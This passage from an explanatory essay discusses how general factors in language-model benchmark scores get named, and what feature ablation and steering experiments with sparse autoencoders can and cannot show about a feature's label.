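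Some of the correlation between benchmarks comes from progress over time. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 30% on each of two benchmarks, while the other half are new and average 70%. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Across all the models, the scores will still correlate at 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, because the newer models do better on both benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives a similar warning about benchmarks that cover a long period with few scores.

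Krakauer tried to deal with this by dividing models into four periods. The first component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 79%, 92%, 80% and 64% of it in turn. Krakauer suggests that general ability is giving way to specialisation. But the periods contain only three, eight, seven and four models. With three models, the first component has to account for at least half the variance, whatever the scores are. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and the apparent decline could easily be chance.

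The common cause might also be something other than an ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 language models on 19 tasks. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in this factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for model size.

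Kearns then built a statistical model that includes size and allows scores to level off near their minimum and maximum. In this model, three smaller factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. A version that allowed for levelling off but left out size gave nearly the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of the allowance for levelling off, not the control for size. Separately, removing the effect of size reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Model size explains part of the general factor, but "model size" would be a poor name for it.

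Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) shows how a factor gets a name in practice. The first component of the benchmark scores accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second, which was only borderline significant, had positive weights for benchmarks on which models act as agents, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights for some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The analyst first described it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. A colleague who saw the results said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

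If OpenAI released a model that was excellent at operating computers and poor at vision, it would score high on "Claudiness", and that name would look silly, while "good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths" would still fit. "Claudiness" does suggest a possible explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but the explanation would be the company's priorities, not an ingredient of Claude called Claudiness. The name is probably safer than a serious one, because it is a joke and few people will mistake it for a cause.

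Epoch AI also filled gaps in the data with scores from similar models. This tends to strengthen existing patterns, which is another reason to be cautious about a borderline component.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the larger component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on every task. In a "contingent" world, developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want all of them. Either would produce a strong first component, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories predict the same correlations. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because effort on coding had not made Claude exceptional at advanced maths. Researchers could test this more directly than psychologists can test theories of g, by training copies of one model on different skills and checking which other scores improve.

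The name of the general component can also change without any new evidence. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a score for "general capability". Epoch AI describes the score as an abstract number, but then writes that on some benchmarks "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". The calculation doesn't show that the index measures intelligence. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac also found a strong general factor in model scores, but they preferred to call it "achievement", the term Kelley paired with "intelligence" in his example of the jangle fallacy.

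*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine how far apart the index's scores are. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. The index comes from comparing models with one another, just as g comes from comparing people, so it can't show that any one model contains a component for general capability.

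### What an experiment on a feature can show

Researchers can change a feature and watch what happens, which they can't do with g. They can ablate the feature (remove its contribution to the activation) or steer with it (add more of its direction). If the output changes, the direction has an effect. This is better causal evidence than psychologists have for g.

Changing a model's output by suppressing a feature is not evidence that the feature's label is right, because the label plays no part in the experiment. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coffee" feature in a sentence about a funeral, the effect was real even though the label was wrong. If a model lies mostly when playing a character, suppressing a feature for either deception or fictional dialogue could make it lie less, so we can't tell from the effect alone which of those labels is right.

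The experiment has to isolate the feature. If a researcher replaces an activation with the version rebuilt by an SAE, the reconstruction error disappears as well, and this may change the output by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, D is the dictionary, and z and z′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. If the strengths don't change, neither does the activation.

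A clean edit can still suggest the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example based on 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the network's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Input B produces (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so only the third causes the difference in output.

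The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is a good detector of input A, with a strength of 1.41 on A and 0 on B. If we copy A's strength along this direction into B, B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, the same as A's. The third number, which normally carries the difference between the inputs, hasn't changed. The experiment makes the direction seem to carry that difference because the edit moved information from a number that has no effect on the output to one that can affect it but wasn't in use.

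Ablation doesn't reveal the mistake. Removing the direction from A leaves (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The direction therefore looks sufficient and necessary, although the network doesn't use it to tell A from B. Testing its two parts separately reveals the problem, because changing the first number has no effect and the second is the same for both inputs. In a real network, researchers first have to work out which parts of a direction the later layers respond to.

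Ablation can also miss a feature that matters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that if several features carry the same information, the network can still use the others after one is removed. The paper therefore uses steering, but acknowledges that steering can push activations outside the range the network normally produces.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a case of this kind of redundancy. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, three features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three sometimes made the model write placeholders instead of the content. A strict count found such placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions disturbed the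 activations by a similar amount. The three labels give no indication that writing a recipe depends on these features.

A feature's effect can also change with the strength of the edit. When asked about itself, the same Qwen model normally gave a disclaimer about being an AI 87.5% of the time. At the highest amplification of the "AI self-disclaimer" feature, this rate fell to zero, although amplification should have raised it. At half that setting, the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result, as the model replaced its disclaimers with talk of "we".

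Such switches may be rare. A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent switch, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say the text was already breaking down at the strengths where one might have appeared. They also found that standard checks for repetition and length missed much of this breakdown. An experimenter could therefore mistake damage to the model for evidence about what a feature means.

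In one driving model, what activated a feature was a weak guide to what the feature did. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) measured how features responded when researchers added stop signs or pedestrians to an image, or turned a green light red. It then compared these responses with the change in braking when researchers amplified each feature. The two had the same sign in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. Their correlation was 0.172, so the response to the image accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking. The two are aligned on average, as the paper argues, but a feature's response to the image does little to predict its effect on braking.

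In a model for radiology reports, steering produced no visible change in about 35% of cases, according to *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025). Across all features, unintended changes to the reports were more common than intended ones. Even a successful edit is not strong evidence that the SAE found the right direction, because Korznikov and colleagues got almost equally good edits from features whose directions had stayed close to random.

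It would help to give a feature two descriptions, one of the inputs that activate it and one of what happens when someone changes it, with the range of strengths tested. The Qwen feature could then be described as "active on AI self-disclaimers; when amplified, reduces them and sometimes produces philosophical musing". This is too long for a name, but it would stop a reader from assuming the feature causes the model's disclaimers.
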